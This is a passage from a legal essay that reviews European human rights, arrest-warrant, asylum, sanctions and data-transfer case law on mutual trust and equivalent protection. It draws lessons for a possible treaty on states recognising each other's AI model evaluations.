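Judge Georg Ress wrote separately that the case needed no presumption and that the idea might be dangerous. He noted that the majority had examined the Community's procedures but had hardly looked at how the Court of Justice decided property cases. His attempt to define "manifestly deficient" included cases where the Court of Justice had no jurisdiction, interpreted individuals' access too narrowly, or obviously misapplied a Convention right, for instance by departing from settled Strasbourg case law. On his reading, EU states would face scrutiny not much lighter than Russia or Ukraine. The majority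 did not define the phrase, and it has stayed vague, so the Strasbourg judges can adjust it with little warning to national courts.

### What happens when nobody asks the EU court

Part of the six judges' worry came true in *Michaud v. France* (2012). Patrick Michaud, a Paris lawyer, objected to rules that made lawyers report clients they suspected of money laundering. France had introduced the rules to carry out EU directives. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the reporting duty violated professional secrecy. The Court of Justice had considered whether such duties violated the client's right to a fair trial, but not whether they violated the lawyer's own right to confidential correspondence.

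The Strasbourg judges held that the presumption did not apply because France had not made full use of the EU's machinery for protecting rights, which was equivalent in principle. They also noted that directives, unlike the regulation in Bosphorus, let each state choose how to carry them out. (In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece*, a 2011 asylum case, they had already held Belgium fully responsible for a transfer that EU law did not oblige it to make.) The judges then reviewed the French rules and upheld them. The rules covered lawyers' work on financial and property deals but not their work in court, and a lawyer's report went first to the head of the bar, who could decline to pass it on.

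So the presumption now applied only if the state had no room for manoeuvre and the EU's supervisory mechanism had had a real chance to examine the problem. An AI treaty could adopt the second condition by denying the presumption to any evaluation that had not gone through the tested state's own review procedure.

In December 2014 the Court of Justice blocked a draft agreement for the EU to join the Convention, partly because it thought Strasbourg's scrutiny would upset mutual trust among member states. The president of the Strasbourg court replied that his court now had to protect citizens from the consequences more than ever. Johansen (2016), who quotes this reply, nevertheless found the Bosphorus presumption "still alive and kicking" in its next test, the Avotiņš judgment, which extended it for the first time to mutual recognition between EU states.

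Pēteris Avotiņš, a Latvian, had signed a deed acknowledging a debt of $100,000 to a Cypriot company. A court in Cyprus sent a summons to an address in Riga, where somebody signed for it with a name that did not appear to be his. The court then ruled in his absence that he had to pay. Avotiņš said he learned of the judgment only in June 2006, more than two years later, from a bailiff. A regional court in Latvia refused to enforce it, but the Latvian Supreme Court ordered enforcement, and he paid about €129,000.

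In *Avotiņš v. Latvia* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation by sixteen votes to one. It applied the presumption even though the Latvian judges had never consulted the EU Court of Justice, because Avotiņš had not asked them to and had raised no serious question about what EU law meant. The Latvian Supreme Court had dismissed his complaint because he had not appealed in Cyprus, without properly establishing whether he could have. The majority thought this regrettable, but Cypriot law had let him apply at any time to have the judgment set aside, and he had not tried. *Joint Concurring Opinion of Judges Lemmens and Briede* (2016) agrees that there was no violation but regrets being unable to follow all of this reasoning. It describes the majority as finding a shortcoming and then excusing it because it was not a manifest deficiency.

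Judge András Sajó dissented. He accepted that states in a common legal system could assume that their partners respected the Convention, but the assumption did not prove that a partner had done so in a given case. He thought the recognising state should check whenever the person affected plausibly argued that its partner had ignored a right. His rule would require more checking than the majority's. It may also be the least that a rival would accept, because the recognising state's duty to check would depend on the evidence before it rather than on its general opinion of the other side.

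The majority had partly agreed with Sajó, saying that national courts must not apply mutual recognition mechanically and must examine any serious and substantiated complaint of a manifest deficiency that EU law could not remedy. *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France* (2021), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, shows how this rule works when a complaint succeeds.

### The presumption falls over three square metres

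Romania had sentenced Codrut Moldovan to seven and a half years in prison for forcing six people to beg for him, and it asked France to surrender him. He gave the appeal court in Riom several Strasbourg judgments on overcrowded Romanian prisons, and the French judges asked Romania where he would serve his sentence. Romania answered that it would probably be Gherla prison, where he would have 2–3 square metres of personal space, including the bed and furniture. The French judges recorded this as "at least 2-3 sq. m" and surrendered him in August 2016.

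The Strasbourg judges treat three square metres of floor per prisoner as the minimum. They held that the presumption applied, because the French court had worked within limits already set by the Court of Justice, but that the protection had been manifestly deficient. The French judges had enough information to see a real risk, but they misread Romania's answer and did not compare it with earlier judgments on the same prison. Romania's other promises used standard wording. The French court had also asked that any other prison be as good as Gherla, which was no safeguard because Gherla was below the minimum and nobody knew which prison it would be. Julié and Fauvarque (2021), in *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France*, note that the Strasbourg court had never before found that carrying out a European arrest warrant violated the ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment.

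Moldovan needed to show that the recognising court had seen specific, credible evidence about the place where he was being sent and had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. He did not have to prove that the EU system, or even the arrest warrant, was faulty. The judges ruled on how France had read the assurance and expressly declined to rule on Romania's conduct. An AI institute that accepts a foreign report could fail in the same way, by treating a hedged finding as more certain than it is or by ignoring what it already knows about the laboratory.

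The other applicant, Gregorian Bivolaru, led a yoga movement. Sweden had recognised him as a refugee from Romania a year before Romania joined the EU. How that status affected a later arrest warrant was a serious question that the Court of Justice had never answered, but France's Court of Cassation refused to refer it. As in *Michaud*, the Strasbourg judges therefore dropped the presumption, examined the surrender themselves and found no violation. Moldovan had won even though the presumption applied to his case. Without the presumption, the court must examine the case itself, but it may well reach the same result, as it did for Michaud and Bivolaru.

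### Kadi: a list without a hearing

On 17 October 2001 a Security Council committee added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people linked to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida or the Taliban. The EU copied the entry two days later and froze his assets. The committee, made up of the Council's fifteen members, added and removed names by consensus. Kadi had no hearing and was not shown the evidence against him.

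Kadi sued in the EU courts. In 2005 the lower court, then called the Court of First Instance, decided that obligations under the UN Charter took precedence over Community law. It checked the listing only against *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law that no state may set aside, and found no breach.

The European Court of Justice's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council* (2008) overturned that decision. It held that EU legislation had to respect fundamental rights even when it carried out a UN order, and that EU courts had to review such legislation in full. The judges declined to defer to the UN's own procedure for re-examining listings because it was still essentially diplomatic. A listed person could ask to be removed, but any member of the committee could block the request, and the person had no right to see the committee's reasons or evidence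 or to appear before it, even through a representative. The EU had given Kadi no evidence either, so he could not defend himself, and the judges could not review the case against him because nobody had shown it to them.

The commentary *Joined Cases C-402/05P and C-415/05P, Yassin Abdullah Kadi* interprets the ruling to mean that the Community's core rights prevail over any obligation under international law, including Security Council resolutions. The judges said, more cautiously, that they were reviewing an EU regulation and not the resolution, and that annulling the regulation did not affect the resolution's rank in international law. This is formally correct, but the resolution was still binding on EU states, which would have breached it by releasing the money.

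The judgment had little practical effect at first. Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations* (2008) reports that the judges gave the EU three months to supply reasons before the annulment took effect. The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again that November, so his assets stayed frozen.

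### Evidence that the EU had never seen

The summary included allegations that a charity Kadi had founded worked with al-Qaida and that an attack on a US facility in Saudi Arabia might have been planned at a Bosnian bank in which he held shares. Kadi answered the allegations in detail and sued again. He won in the lower court in 2010, and on 18 July 2013 the Court of Justice dismissed appeals by the Commission, the Council and Britain.

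In this second judgment, usually called Kadi II, the judges explained how a court should deal with secret evidence. The authority that lists somebody must show that at least one sufficient reason for the listing is well founded, and the listed person does not have to prove innocence. The authority need not produce its whole file, only the evidence that supports the reasons it relies on. If it has no such evidence, it can ask the UN committee or the state that proposed the name.

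If the authority withholds some of the material from the listed person on security grounds, the judges examine it themselves and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If the secrecy is unjustified and the authority still refuses to disclose the material, they ignore it. If the secrecy is justified, they look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary, and consider how much weight to give evidence the person could not answer. The lower court adopted rules for receiving such material in 2015.

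None of this helped the EU, because it had no secret evidence to offer. The judges found most of the allegations specific enough for Kadi to answer, but he denied them and the EU institutions produced no evidence to support them. The institutions had only the committee's summary, and had frozen Kadi's assets for years without seeing the evidence behind it.

A state that accepts a rival's AI findings in summary form would be in the Commission's position. It could repeat a finding but could not defend it if a developer challenged a ban based on it. The Kadi II procedure works well when the recognising state holds the evidence and wants to keep it from the developer, but it cannot compel a foreign government to disclose evidence. It only ensures that the court will not rely on a finding if the government that made it withholds the evidence.

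### The UN Ombudsperson

Governments had been pressing the Security Council for years to make its listing procedures fairer. In 2006 it set up the Focal Point, an office that received requests for removal and forwarded them without assessing them. In December 2009, fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment, it created an independent Ombudsperson for the al-Qaida list. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, took up the post in 2010.

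The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, puts the allegations to the listed person, hears the reply and reports to the committee. Prost asked whether, at the time of her review, there was enough information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing, so old suspicions could cease to justify it. At first she could only set out the arguments, and removal still required the consent of every committee member. In September 2010 the lower EU court held that the procedure fell well short of judicial protection. The following June the Security Council let her recommend removal. A person she recommended for removal came off the list after 60 days unless all the committee's members agreed to keep the name or one of them referred the case to the Security Council.

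Dozens of people have left the list through this procedure, and governments do not appear to have used either route to defeat a recommendation. The committee removed Kadi this way in October 2012, nine months before he won his second case.

The Ombudsperson still had serious limits. She could see only the classified material that each government agreed to show her. The listed person did not see the full report, and the Security Council kept the power to make the final decision. People on other UN sanctions lists had no Ombudsperson at all. In Kadi II, Advocate General Yves Bot, who advised the Court of Justice, thought the new procedure was good enough that EU judges should trust the listings and intervene only against flagrant errors. The judges disagreed and continued to review the listings in full.

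The timing suggests that the EU rulings helped produce the reforms, though the earlier diplomatic campaign makes it hard to say how much. The EU had leverage because asset freezes work badly if a large financial market ignores them. For rival states, the office may be a more realistic model than a court. A reviewer with no power to decide can see secrets that governments would never show a foreign judge, and a default rule can give her recommendation force.

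### Al-Dulimi: the test the Grand Chamber avoided

In *Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2013), a seven-judge chamber of the Strasbourg court applied the Bosphorus test to the UN. The Security Council had listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi, whom it identified as a financial chief of Saddam Hussein's secret services, and his company. Swiss authorities moved to confiscate their assets, and the Swiss Federal Court checked little more than whether the names were on the list. The chamber found that the UN offered no equivalent protection and ruled against Switzerland. *The 'Equivalent Protection Test'* (2014) describes the ruling as a strong echo of Kadi, and its subtitle describes the move from the EU to the UN as a return from Solange II to Solange I.

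The Grand Chamber reached the same result in June 2016, by fifteen votes to two, but without applying the test. The resolution did not expressly forbid courts to review listings, so the judges read it as allowing courts to check them for arbitrariness. They held that Swiss courts should have given Al-Dulimi a genuine chance to show that his listing was arbitrary. This reading meant that Switzerland did not have to choose between the UN and the Convention, but the Security Council may not have intended it.

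### Does an independent court explain the difference?

A Security Council committee, which was not a court, was behind both the grounding of the aircraft in Bosphorus and the freezing of assets in Kadi. Strasbourg could defer in Bosphorus because the Court of Justice, an independent court between the committee and Ireland, had considered the company's property rights. In Kadi there was no such court above the EU. If the Court of Justice had accepted the UN list without review, as the lower court did, Strasbourg would have been deferring to judges who were themselves deferring to a committee of diplomats.

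The explanation needs adjusting to fit the later cases. In *Michaud*, the existence of a court was not enough because nobody had consulted it. Nobody had consulted it in *Avotiņš* either, but Strasbourg still deferred. In the majority's view, Avotiņš had a remedy because he could have asked a Cypriot court to reopen the case. In Moldovan's case, the EU case law was sound, but a French court misapplied it. The presence of an independent court explains fairly well when Strasbourg will begin from trust. It is a much weaker guide to whether the person received any protection, which was the six judges' complaint in 2005.

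The legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca argued that in Kadi the Court of Justice cared more about defending the EU's legal autonomy than about engaging with international law, and that it set a poor example for states looking for reasons to disregard the Security Council. If she is right, even a proper UN tribunal might not have persuaded the court to defer. The evidence is mixed. The judges examined the UN procedure and listed its defects, which they hardly needed to do if autonomy settled the matter. Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro had also suggested that an independent UN tribunal might have released the EU from the duty to review. But the judges never promised to defer if the UN improved its procedure, and they did not defer when it did. The UN has not created a tribunal, so nobody can say which reading is correct.

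The cases also differ in whether the facts were disputed. In Bosphorus everybody agreed that the lease was genuine and that a Yugoslav company owned the aircraft. The courts had only to decide what the regulation meant and whether it was fair, and a second court can check that reasoning by reading the first court's judgment. In Kadi the whole dispute was about the facts, and the people who knew them would not share them. Most disagreements about a frontier model's capabilities would be like the one in Kadi, so a court or panel overseeing the testers would help only if it could see the test records.

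## Arrest warrants and asylum transfers between European states

Two European schemes make states rely on each other as equals, one for criminal suspects and convicts and the other for asylum seekers. A German judge who receives a Hungarian arrest warrant has to decide how far to trust Hungary's prisons, and no higher authority vouches for them. The Court of Justice can tell the judge which test to apply, but the judge still has to find the facts, often by asking the state whose conduct is in doubt.

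### How the two schemes work

The European arrest warrant, which EU states agreed in 2002, replaced extradition between them with surrender from one court to another. A court issues a warrant to prosecute someone or make them serve a sentence, and a court in the state where police find them must normally carry it out. That court should decide within 10 days if the person consents to surrender and within 60 days of the arrest if not, with a possible extension of 30 days. For 32 categories of serious offence, it does not check whether the act is also a crime in its own country. The legislation lists every ground for refusal, and the list does not include poor prison conditions or a lack of judicial independence. However, the legislation also requires states to respect fundamental rights, and the later case law developed from that provision.

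The Dublin rules, named after a 1990 convention, make a single state responsible for each asylum application. Officials work down a ranked list of criteria, such as family ties, visas and the country the person first entered irregularly. If none applies, the first state to receive an application is responsible. A state that thinks another is responsible asks it to take the applicant, and if the other state doesn't reply within two months, it is treated as having agreed. The first state may also choose to examine the application itself, even if the other is responsible.

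Both schemes rest on a duty of mutual trust, best known from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion 2/13* (2014), the ruling that kept the EU out of the European Convention on Human Rights. Except in exceptional circumstances, each EU state must presume that all the others comply with EU law, particularly fundamental rights. A state may not demand more protection of those rights from another state than EU law requires. It also may not check whether the other state has actually respected them in a particular case, except in exceptional cases.

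The judges derived this duty from the premise that all EU members share certain values. Rival states lack that premise, so a presumption between them would have to rest on evidence.

### Greece, where trust first broke down

An Afghan man, known in court as M.S.S., entered the EU through Greece and applied for asylum in Belgium in early 2009. Belgium asked Greece to take him, treated Greece's silence as consent and flew him to Athens that June. Greece's only assurance was a standard letter saying that he could apply for asylum when he arrived. The Greek police locked him up in a crowded, dirty holding centre at the airport, and after his release he lived in a park.

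In *Case of M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that both states had breached the Convention in their treatment of an asylum seeker. Greece was responsible for his detention, his living conditions and the faults in its asylum procedure. Belgium was responsible for exposing him to them by sending him to Greece, because its officials knew or should have known that Greece would not examine his application seriously. Belgium had to pay him €24,900 in damages and Greece €1,000, according to The Irish Times' *Greek authorities violated rights of asylum seeker*.

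Bratza (2011), in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bratza*, disagreed that Belgium was in breach when it made the transfer. Belgian officials had some excuse, because the same court had rejected a complaint about a planned transfer from Britain to Greece in December 2008 and changed its position only as new evidence came in. A recognising state can therefore be blamed for trusting too long even if a court had approved that trust six months earlier.

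The Court of Justice of the European Union took up the same problem that December in *NS (European Union law)* (2011). N.S., another Afghan, had travelled through Greece to Britain, where the law listed Greece as a safe country and denied him an appeal that would have delayed his removal. The court ruled that evidence must be able to overturn any presumption that a country is safe. States may not transfer an asylum seeker if they "cannot be unaware" of systemic deficiencies in the other state's asylum procedure and reception conditions that create a real risk of inhuman or degrading treatment. Smaller breaches of the asylum rules do not prevent a transfer, because otherwise any minor failing could release states from the scheme.

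Belgium, Italy and Poland had argued that governments could not assess each other's asylum systems. The judges replied that reports from charities, the UN refugee agency and the European Commission gave governments enough information to do so. The judges did not require any single report to be conclusive, or any admission from Greece.

Greece's asylum system was overwhelmed. Almost 90 per cent of irregular migrants to the EU in 2010 entered through Greece, and the other states had not agreed to a Commission proposal to allow the suspension of transfers. After the two judgments, governments largely stopped sending people there anyway. Trust had broken down across the whole system, and in December 2016 the Commission recommended resuming transfers gradually from March 2017, with Greece giving an assurance for each person.

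Some governments took the word "systemic" to mean that only a general collapse could stop a transfer. In *Tarakhel v. Switzerland* (2014) the Strasbourg court required Switzerland to obtain individual guarantees from Italy before returning a couple with six children, although Italy's system had not collapsed as Greece's had. In 2017 the Court of Justice accepted that moving a gravely ill person could itself be inhuman, however good the care in the receiving state. The regulation that replaced the Dublin rules in mid-2026 drops the word "systemic", and the test is now whether the applicant would face a real risk of inhuman or degrading treatment because of the transfer.

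A state can also stop cooperating without mistreating anyone. In December 2022, Italy announced that it would temporarily stop accepting most Dublin transfers. Two years later, the Court of Justice held that this announcement did not by itself prove systemic flaws in how Italy treats asylum seekers. An AI clause would need a separate remedy for a partner that stops responding, since a failure to respond is little evidence of the quality of its tests.

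### A general risk, then a specific one

Hungarian courts wanted to prosecute Pál Aranyosi, an 18-year-old living in Bremerhaven, for breaking into a house and a school. Prosecutors in Bremen knew that several Hungarian prisons fell below European minimum standards, so they asked where he would be held. A Hungarian prosecutor answered that detention was not certain and that Hungarian law offered equivalent safeguards "based on European values". The court in Bremen, which also had a Romanian warrant for Robert Căldăraru to serve a prison sentence, asked the Court of Justice whether it could refuse to surrender either man.

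The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2016), which lawyers call *Aranyosi and Căldăraru*, answered the Bremen court and gave judges a way to stop a surrender under EU law. Less than four months earlier, Germany's constitutional court had stopped a surrender to Italy on the basis of the German constitution.

The court first looks for a general risk. It needs evidence that is objective, reliable, specific and up to date, such as judgments of international courts or reports by UN and Council of Europe bodies. The evidence may concern the whole prison system, certain groups of prisoners or certain prisons.

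If the court finds such a risk, it must then ask whether there are substantial grounds to believe that this person will face it. Evidence of generally poor conditions is not enough to refuse a warrant, since the person may be sent to a decent prison or not be imprisoned at all.

This is stricter than the test for asylum transfers in N.S., where systemic deficiencies could be enough. The consequences of refusal may explain the difference. If Britain cannot send an asylum seeker to Greece, another state can examine the application, and Britain must do so itself if finding one would take too long. If Germany refuses to surrender a suspected burglar, he may never stand trial. AI evaluations are closer to the asylum cases, because a state that rejects a foreign evaluation can often run its own if it has access to the model. There is therefore less reason to make a state prove a specific fault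 each time it rejects one.

### The request for information

Between the two steps, the court must ask the authority that issued the warrant where and how it intends to hold the person. It can also ask who inspects the prison, and it can set a deadline. The issuing authority must answer.

While the risk remains, the court postpones surrender but does not abandon it. If it cannot rule out the risk within a reasonable time, it must decide whether to end the procedure. It may not keep the person in custody indefinitely. Postponement is a useful middle course between accepting a doubtful assurance and breaking off cooperation.

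In a Hungarian case in July 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) held that the receiving court should examine only the prisons where the other state intended to hold the person. It also held that a prisoner's right to complain locally about conditions did not rule out a real risk. If the court that issued the warrant gives or endorses an assurance, the receiving court must normally rely on it unless specific evidence contradicts it. In Moldovan's case, the French judges had requested the right information from Romania but misinterpreted its reply.

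A later judgment held that judges may not weigh a risk of inhuman treatment against the effectiveness of the warrant system, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of the European Union clarifies application of EU rules*.

### Judges in Poland

Political pressure on a judge is much harder to observe than the size of a prison cell. In May 2017 Irish police arrested a man called LM on three warrants from Polish courts, which wanted to try him for drug trafficking. By then Poland's governing party was changing how the country appointed and disciplined its judges. The justice minister had also become the chief public prosecutor and had disciplinary powers over court presidents. In December 2017 the Commission formally proposed that the EU find a clear risk of a serious breach of the rule of law in Poland.

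The Irish High Court concluded that the rule of law in Poland had been breached. It asked the Court of Justice whether it still had to examine LM's own case, since a Polish court could hardly guarantee him a fair trial under those conditions.

In *Minister for Justice and Equality (Deficiencies in the System of Justice)* (2018), usually called LM, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the two-step test to judicial independence. A real risk of trial by a court that is not independent can justify refusing surrender. But the Irish judges had to establish whether Poland's problems with judicial independence affected the courts that would try LM, the wanted man. If so, they had to consider his personal situation, the offence and the circumstances of the warrant, and ask the Polish court for any further information they needed. That November the Irish High Court ordered his surrender,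 and the Supreme Court upheld the order a year later.

The District Court in Amsterdam followed this procedure in 2020 for a Polish warrant against L, a suspected drug trafficker. It sent questions to the court in Poznań that had issued the warrant. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *L and P* (2020) records, the Poznań court answered most of them but not those about the Disciplinary Chamber, a new section of the Polish Supreme Court that could punish judges. It told the Amsterdam court to ask the Supreme Court directly. The Amsterdam court tried to do so through Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, but received no reply.

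The Amsterdam judges thought the changes in Poland now affected every judge, so every defendant lacked an independent court and there was nothing left to examine at the second step. The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2020. According to its press release, *The existence of evidence of systemic or generalised deficiencies concerning judicial independence* (2020), such deficiencies in Poland's courts did not justify refusing every Polish warrant, even if they had increased.

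The Amsterdam court tried again with two more Polish cases, X and Y. This time it pointed to the National Council of the Judiciary, which helps select Polish judges. Under a 2017 law, politicians chose most of the council's members. In February 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) held that a judge's appointment through the council was not enough to justify refusing surrender.

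The wanted person must produce specific evidence. Someone already convicted by a Polish court must point to something about the judges who heard the case, for example that the justice minister had temporarily assigned one of them to that court and could remove that judge at any time without giving reasons. Someone awaiting trial usually cannot know who the judges will be. The Court of Justice held that this was not a ground for refusal either, but that the receiving court must consider other evidence, such as officials' public statements about the case. The receiving court may also treat a lack of sincere cooperation from the other side as evidence of risk. That rule would have helped Amsterdam in 2020, and an AI clause could usefully apply it to testers who leave questions unanswered.

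### Why decline alone did not suspend recognition

The Court of Justice gave two main reasons for keeping the second step. One was that, if general deficiencies were enough, people could escape justice by fleeing Poland even when nothing threatened the fairness of their own trials. That impunity would undermine their victims' rights.

The other reason was that judges who refused all Polish warrants on their own authority would in practice be suspending the system for Poland, a decision that belongs to national leaders. The preamble to the arrest warrant legislation says that states may suspend the system for a member only after the European Council, which is made up of those leaders, has determined that the member seriously and persistently breached the EU's values.

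The leaders never took it. All of them except the accused state's must agree, and Hungary, which soon faced a similar procedure, had promised to protect Poland. The Commission withdrew its proposal in May 2024, after a change of government in Warsaw. Judges could not suspend recognition because that power belonged to politicians, who could not agree to use it. A case note on LM, *Who is Afraid of the European Council?* (2018), refers in its subtitle to the court's "cautious approach". That caution is defensible as a reading of the legislation, but it left the power to suspend recognition system-wide with a body that was unlikely ever to use it.

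Some courts refused individual warrants. A court in Karlsruhe (not the constitutional court) refused to surrender a German citizen three weeks before the L and P ruling, according to Rule of Law's *A German court refuses to extradite a German citizen to Poland*. Courthouse News reports a refusal by the Dutch court the same year.

EU member states rarely refuse arrest warrants on human rights grounds. They issued roughly 15,000 to 20,000 warrants a year between 2017 and 2021 and reported on the order of a hundred such refusals a year to the Commission, though their reporting is incomplete. Nobody appears to have published a full count of refusals over the independence of Polish judges, but the known cases are few. They could be few because most Polish trials were fair or because the test for refusal was too hard to meet, and it is not possible to tell which from the totals.

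### Horizontal Solange

In 2013, after the Greek cases, the legal scholar Iris Canor named this kind of review "horizontal Solange". The German Solange rulings were vertical because a national court set conditions for accepting European law. In Canor's horizontal version, each state trusts the others as long as they protect the essence of fundamental rights. If one fails to do so, the others must stop cooperating with it where cooperation would make them party to the violation.

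In the horizontal version, any court that receives a warrant may refuse it, whereas in the German version a single constitutional court kept the reserve power. A Dutch court and an Irish court can therefore reach different conclusions about the same Polish court, though the Court of Justice keeps them roughly consistent by setting the test.

Critics of the Polish rulings object mainly to the second step, which they regard as nearly impossible to prove. A government that can discipline judges does not need to contact one about a particular drug case, because the judge may become more careful anyway, leaving no evidence in the file. A defendant who does not yet know the judges' names cannot investigate them. The receiving court can ask for information, but only from the court whose independence is in question.

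The second step can reasonably be defended because it protects ordinary prosecutions from a quarrel about constitutional politics. The Polish government probably had no interest in how LM's trial ended, and a judge whom politicians helped to appoint can still try a drug trafficking case fairly. The step works less well where the government does have an interest, because pressure is then more likely and those applying it have more reason to hide it. A government would have such an interest in tests of a national AI champion, and a foreign institute would struggle to prove that pressure had altered a particular report.

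In other cases, the Court of Justice has given far more weight to how some Polish judges were appointed than it did in X and Y. In December 2023 it refused to answer questions from a chamber of the Polish Supreme Court because the chamber was not an independent tribunal established by law, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice declares inadmissible a request for a preliminary ruling* reports. In an opinion published in April 2025, an Advocate General considered whether final decisions by such a body should stand (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). In September 2025 the Court held that a lower court must treat such a decision as void where EU law requires it. These cases concerned particular panels at the top of the Polish court system, not the criminal courts that try most of the people Poland wants returned.

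### The test since 2022

The arrest warrant test still has two steps, with one clear exception. In January 2023, in a case about Spain's warrants for Catalan separatist politicians in Belgium, the Court of Justice held that a court could not refuse surrender over doubts about a fair trial unless it first found deficiencies in the system or in the treatment of an identifiable group. Three months later, in an Italian case about a seriously ill man wanted by Croatia, it allowed judges to postpone surrender, and eventually refuse it, because of his health alone. They did not have to find deficiencies in Croatia first, because the danger came from his condition.

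*Alchaster* (July 2024) is more relevant to states outside a common legal order because it involved Britain, which has left the EU but still exchanges suspects with it under their trade and cooperation agreement. A man wanted in Northern Ireland on terrorism charges argued that Britain's new rules on early release would lengthen his punishment retroactively. The Court of Justice held that the two-step test depended on the special trust between EU members and did not apply to Britain. The Irish court had to examine the alleged risk for itself, without first requiring proof of a general failing, and ask Britain for information and guarantees where needed.

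Britain is a democracy, a party to the European Convention and a former member that had used the warrant for years, yet it does not get the full presumption. Rival states could hardly expect to get it either. *Alchaster* suggests a more realistic starting point for them, in which cooperation remains the rule but a well-founded doubt about one case requires the recognising state to examine that case itself.

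## Personal data sent from Europe to the United States

Unlike Britain before it left the EU, the United States has never had the full presumption of trust. The European Commission has nevertheless approved it three times since 2000 as a safe destination for Europeans' personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) struck down the first two approvals, mainly because of what US intelligence agencies could do with the data. The court had to decide how far to trust an ally's security services, which work in secret, and rivals would face the same difficulty.

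### How an adequacy decision works

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts exports of personal data so that companies cannot escape European privacy rules by moving the data abroad. An adequacy decision lifts the restriction for a country or for part of its economy. *Cross-Border 'Data Adequacy' Frameworks under GATS Article VII* (Saluste, 2025) counted 15 jurisdictions with such a decision, including Japan, Israel and Britain. Without one, a company can still export data under standard contractual clauses, which are terms written by the European Commission in which the recipient promises European-style protection, but each company has to arrange this for itself.

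Before it decides, the Commission examines the country's privacy rules, its security agencies' access to data, the remedies open to foreigners and the independence of its regulators. *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law* explains that the Commission negotiates with the country at the same time, so it can ask for changes. A committee of member states must then approve the decision. The Commission has to monitor the country continuously after that and carry out a full review at least every four years. If protection gets worse, the Commission can amend, suspend or revoke the decision, and the country has no right of appeal.

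Individuals can challenge a Commission decision by complaining to their national privacy regulator, which must examine the complaint independently. If the regulator finds the complaint convincing, it brings the case to a national court, which can refer the question to the CJEU. Only the CJEU can declare the decision invalid, and until it does, no regulator may stop a transfer on the ground that the Commission misjudged the foreign country's law.

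### Schrems I and the end of Safe Harbour

Under the first US scheme, Safe Harbour, American companies declared to the US Department of Commerce that they followed a set of privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against companies that violated them. By September 2013, 3,246 companies had joined. In June 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a programme through which the National Security Agency obtained data from large US internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the regulator in Ireland, where Facebook has its European subsidiary. The regulator refused to investigate because the European Commission had approved Safe Harbour, and the Irish High Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

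In *Schrems* (2015), now known as Schrems I, the CJEU interpreted the word "adequate", which the legislation did not define. It held that a foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical. The country may use different means if they work in practice. After finding a country's protection adequate, the Commission must recheck that finding periodically and whenever evidence casts doubt on it. A court reviewing the finding must take account of what has happened since it was made.

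Germany's constitutional court had used almost the same phrase in Solange II, but no challenger has ever met that court's test. The CJEU said its own review should be strict because so many people's rights were at stake. The wording of an equivalence test is therefore little guide to how demanding it will be until one knows how strictly the court will review compliance.

Safe Harbour failed that review. Its principles bound companies but not the US government, and a company had to disregard them whenever they conflicted with national security requirements. The Commission had not found that US law limited surveillance of Europeans' data or gave Europeans a remedy against it, and the FTC could deal only with commercial disputes. The judges added that general access to the content of people's communications would violate the essence of the right to privacy, and that a law offering no legal remedy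 would violate the essence of the right to judicial protection.

The judges ruled the decision invalid because the Commission had never established that US protection was adequate. They did not formally rule that it was inadequate. The Commission's own papers supported the ruling. In November 2013 the Commission had written that every company involved in PRISM appeared to be a member of Safe Harbour, and that Europeans had no way to have their data corrected or erased.

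The judgment of 6 October 2015 provided for no transition, so transfers that relied only on Safe Harbour immediately lost their legal basis. Data kept moving because companies switched to standard contractual clauses and national regulators agreed to hold off joint enforcement until the end of January 2016. Hamburg's regulator later fined three companies that had been slow to switch, none more than €11,000.

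### Schrems II and the end of Privacy Shield

The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016. By then President Obama had issued a directive, PPD-28, that set some limits on surveillance of foreigners. The State Department also appointed an ombudsperson to take Europeans' complaints. Schrems had meanwhile revised his complaint because Facebook acknowledged that it sent much of its data to the United States under standard contractual clauses.

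In *Case C-311/18* (2020), known as Schrems II, the CJEU went further than in its first judgment and assessed US surveillance law directly. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies target foreigners outside the United States and compel US companies to help. A special court approves the programmes once a year but does not check whether the agencies have chosen each target properly. The CJEU found that the statute set no limits on this power and gave foreigners no guarantees.

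The judges' other concern was Executive Order 12333, under which agencies can collect data on its way to the United States, for instance from undersea cables. Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28) allowed them to collect this data in bulk where they could not single out a target, and no court reviewed the collection. The US government also admitted to the judges that PPD-28 gave foreigners no rights they could enforce in court. The ombudsperson did not make up for this, because she belonged to the State Department, had no special protection against dismissal and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

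Privacy Shield ended on the day of the judgment, 16 July 2020. The judges declined to keep it in force temporarily, because the GDPR still permitted some necessary transfers, such as those needed to carry out a contract with the person concerned. This time the regulators announced there would be no grace period. The CJEU's press release, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), stressed that the standard contractual clauses remained valid. Because a contract between two companies does not bind the National Security Agency, the judges required exporters to check whether the recipient could keep its promises under local law, and required regulators to stop the transfer if it could not.

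Most companies kept transferring data under the clauses, with more legal paperwork and sometimes more encryption. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend its transfers within about five months. The Commission approved a third US scheme that July, before the deadline, and Facebook had still not had to stop its transfers ten years after Schrems complained.

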